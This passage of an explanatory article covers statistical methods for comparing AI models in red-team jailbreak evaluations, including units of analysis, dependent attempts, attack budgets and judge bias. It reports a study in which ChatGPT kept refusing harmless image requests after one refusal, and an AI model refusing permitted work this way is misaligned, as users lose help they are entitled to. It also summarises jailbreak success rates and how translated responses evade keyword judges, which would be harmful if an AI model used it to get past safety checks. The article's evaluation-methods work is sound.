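If the team repeats the same prompts on both models, it can calculate the difference in successes for each prompt. Under the null hypothesis, each difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign. With five prompts there are 32 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.063. As with McNemar's test, the team needs at least six prompts to get a p-value below 0.05.

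Fisher's exact test requires a whole number of independent trials, so dividing the table's counts by the design effect does not make the test valid for dependent attempts. The design effect only corrects the variance, and an effective sample size such as 26.3 is not a count of actual trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) warns against making the same adjustment for exact confidence intervals, which have the same requirement.

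Kaur recommends methods that model the dependence directly. A beta-binomial model gives each prompt its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution. Generalised estimating equations adjust the standard errors for correlation within each prompt. When researchers test several models on the same prompts in repeated sessions, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) suggests a crossed random-effects model, which separately estimates how much results vary between prompts. The paper also cites a warning that ignoring clusters can make standard errors three or more times too small, which corresponds to a design effect of at least nine.

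These models need enough prompts to estimate how much prompts vary. Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text, and gave each group its own success probability. At the average setting of their simulation, two questions in the same group had a correlation of 0.5. In small samples, ordinary intervals contained the true success rate too rarely, both with and without the usual correction for clusters. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every sample size, though it had the advantage of assuming the same distributions that generated the data. With five prompts per AI model, a permutation test is safer because it doesn't require an estimate of the correlation.

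Different prompts can also form clusters. Red teams often write many versions of one template, and a model that resists one version will probably resist the others. With 25 versions per template and a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes within a template, the design effect is 3.4, so 100 prompts give about as much information as 29 independent ones.

Comparing models on the same questions removes much of this correlation, because a topic that is hard for both models has little effect on the difference between them. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured the correlation of these differences within each of 14 subjects in a knowledge benchmark and found a median of only 0.001. But the design effect grows with cluster size, and each subject had about 859 questions, so even a correlation of 0.001 gives a design effect of 1.9.

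### The unit of analysis in published studies

In *The Violation State*, DeVilling (2026) tested whether ChatGPT keeps refusing harmless image requests after it has refused to remove a watermark from a photograph. Thirty conversations began with the watermark request and ten did not, and each then included the same four harmless image requests. ChatGPT refused 116 of the 120 harmless requests in the first group and none of the 40 in the second. DeVilling used Fisher's test on these 160 requests and reported a p-value below 0.0001.

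The unit of analysis should be the conversation. The study's hypothesis is that one refusal affects later requests in the same conversation, so those requests can't be independent. The four requests that succeeded after a watermark refusal were in four different conversations, so all 30 conversations included at least one refusal of a harmless request, compared with none of the ten controls. Fisher's test on conversations gives a p-value of about 1 in 850 million. Counting only conversations where ChatGPT refused all four requests, the result is 26 in 30 against 0 in 10, and the p-value is about 1 in 850,000. The effect is so large that using the wrong unit didn't change the conclusion, but it could easily do so in a comparison as close as the running example.

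*Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (Misra, Okite and Mihalcea, 2026), a study of child safety, matches its tests to its designs. It measured how often six models responded unsuitably to requests from teenage users, and compared 75 ordinary requests for films and series with 43 requests about subjects such as drugs and sex. Fisher's test is suitable here, with the request as the unit, because the two sets of requests are separate. The difference was significant for five of the six models. The exception was Gemini 3 Flash, which responded unsuitably to 33.3% of the film and series requests and 18.6% of the others (p = 0.094).

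The two sets also differ in subject, so Misra and colleagues changed one word in each of the 75 film requests, for example by asking for an "explicit" film. They then compared each original request with its altered version using the exact McNemar test. When "explicit" was added, 23 of Claude Haiku 4.5's responses changed from unsuitable to suitable and 12 changed the other way (p = 0.090). They made 18 such comparisons, and about one would be significant by chance if the added words had no effect. This isn't a serious concern, because 14 had p-values below 0.001. However, many of the 75 requests are near-paraphrases of each other, so the results may not extend to other kinds of request.

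A researcher comparing two of the six models should again use McNemar's test, since all the models received the same requests. The test requires the number of requests on which the two models differed, which can't be calculated from the published success rates.

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 distinct harmful requests. One family of attacks disguised each request in six ways, and the success rate counts each version as a separate attempt. The rate is therefore calculated over 46,956 attempts per model, of which 80 succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 17 against Fable 5.

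The intent is a better unit of analysis, because six disguised versions of one request aren't independent. The team could record whether any of the six worked on each model and apply McNemar's test to the intents. The difference would probably remain significant. If the 46,956 attempts were independent, 80 against 17 would be a difference of about 6.4 standard errors. With six attempts per intent, the design effect can't exceed 6, so the difference would still be at least 2.6 standard errors after allowing for dependence within intents.

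The right unit also depends on how widely the red team wants to generalise. Franco groups the intents into 55 subcategories, and the models have very different weak points. In the main comparison, attacks about developing software exploits succeeded 21.9% of the time on Opus 4.8 and never on Fable 5 or Fable 5.1. Attacks about psychological manipulation succeeded 45.6% of the time on Fable 5.1. To predict which model would be safer on new kinds of harm, a team should treat the subcategories as the units, which reduces the sample from thousands to 55.

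Some publications don't give readers enough detail to choose the unit. Kaur discusses a safety test of Anthropic's Claude 2 in which four of 328 prompts led to a response that was worse than a standard refusal. The 95% confidence interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the developers sampled five responses per prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response.

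### Attackers who learn between attempts

A human attacker usually learns from each attempt. If an attacker finds a trick on the seventh attempt against model A and reuses it for the last three, the result is four successes in ten. The successes in the running example could therefore come from a single discovery.

Suppose one attacker makes ten attempts on model A and another makes ten on model B. The models are equally vulnerable, and on each attempt, each attacker has a 10% chance of finding a trick that works from then on. An attacker who finds it on the first attempt succeeds ten times, while 35% of attackers never find it. Fisher's test on the 20 attempts then has a false-positive rate of 42%.

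Kaur counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, even if an expert makes a hundred attempts, each based on the last. To repeat the trial independently, the team has to start again with a different attacker, or a different random seed for an automated one, and use nothing from the earlier campaign. No test can separate the difference between the models from luck or skill if the team runs only one campaign per model. With several attackers per model, the team can apply Fisher's test to the number of campaigns that succeeded.

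If the same attackers work on both models, they may do better on the second because of what they learned on the first. The team can randomly assign half of them to start with each model, then compare each attacker's two results. Or, as with adaptive allocation, it can finish searching for attacks first and count only new attempts.

### Different budgets, attackers and judges

Even with independent attempts, a significant result may reflect a difference in how the team tested the models. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together suffice for a meaningful comparison of success rates: the underlying probabilities are comparable, which they call "conceptual coherence", and the measured rates are valid estimates of those probabilities.

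Unequal numbers of tries violate the first condition. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison of two attack methods on one model, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The method with the higher rate had 392 responses per request from which to pick a success, while the other had one. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try will succeed at least once in 392 independent tries 98% of the time. The difference between 89% and 31% would be highly significant under Fisher's test, but the result wouldn't show whether the method or the number of tries was responsible.

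Nguyen and colleagues show that such choices can reverse a ranking. They compared two attacks on the model Vicuna, one that rewrites the request and one that uses fictional scenarios. The rewriting attack led by 32 percentage points when it could produce up to 25 responses and the other only one, but it trailed by 50 points when both could produce up to five. The change also reduced the number of separate searches the rewriting attack made, so the number of responses may not be the only cause of the reversal.

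The attacker can also differ between the two models' attempts. Franco used one AI model to attack Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a newer one several months later to attack Fable 5.1. The higher success rate against Fable 5.1 could partly reflect a better attacker. Franco acknowledges this and treats the direction of the difference as more reliable than its size.

Judges can create differences between models that don't exist. Let *t* be the share of real jailbreaks that a judge marks as successes, and *f* the share of failed attempts that it wrongly marks as successes. The expected success rate is then

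measured rate = *t* × true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models have the same true jailbreak rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, yet the measured rates average 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of the first model's real jailbreaks and wrongly flags 16% of its failed attempts, compared with 90% and 30% for the second model. The judge's overall accuracy doesn't reveal this difference because it is the same for both models. More attempts make Fisher's test more likely to report a difference between the models' true rates when there is none, and with 1,000 attempts per model it almost always would.

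Wrong flags matter most when jailbreaks are rare. Suppose both models have a true jailbreak rate of 1%, and the judge flags 90% of real jailbreaks but also wrongly flags 1% of failed attempts on one model and 5% on the other. The measured rates would be about 2% and 6%. In a real case of this kind, two judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's unusual way of responding safely as a jailbreak.

The choice of judge can matter more than any other difference. Nguyen and colleagues found that attacks in less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time under keyword matching but 2.7% under an AI judge. The AI judge considered whether a response was specific and convincing, while keyword matching only checks for phrases that indicate a refusal. On one model, 31 of the 50 final responses only translated the request back into English, which avoids those phrases without answering the request. If a red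 team used keyword matching for model A and the AI judge for model B, two identical models could appear to differ by more than ninety percentage points.

Both models need the same judge, but the comparison can still depend on how strict the judging standard is. Franco had five AI judges mark each apparent success. When at least four had to agree, Fable 5.1 had a higher success rate than Opus 4.8, at 8.19% against 5.76%. When only two had to agree, Fable 5.1 had the lower rate, at 9.75% against 9.91%. The team should therefore report whether a different standard would change the result.

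A judge may also give different verdicts on the same response. Monteuuis and colleagues found that the success rates of jailbreak attacks fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when the judge had to mark a response as harmful ten times in a row instead of once. If such errors are equally common for both models, they mainly reduce the test's power. But when there are few attempts, one verdict can change the result. In the running example, changing one of model A's failures to a success lowers Fisher's p-value from 0.087 to 0.033, and changing one of its successes to a failure raises it to 0.21.

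Asking the same judge repeatedly helps little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 between repeated verdicts on one benchmark, so ten verdicts gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Repetition also can't remove a consistent bias against one model.

If the team knows a judge's error rates for each model, it can solve the formula above for the true rate:

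true rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

In the example with two equal models, this gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60, which are both 50%. The team has to estimate *t* and *f* separately for each model from responses that people have marked, and those estimates add uncertainty. With only twenty responses, it is easier to have people mark all of them without knowing which model wrote which.
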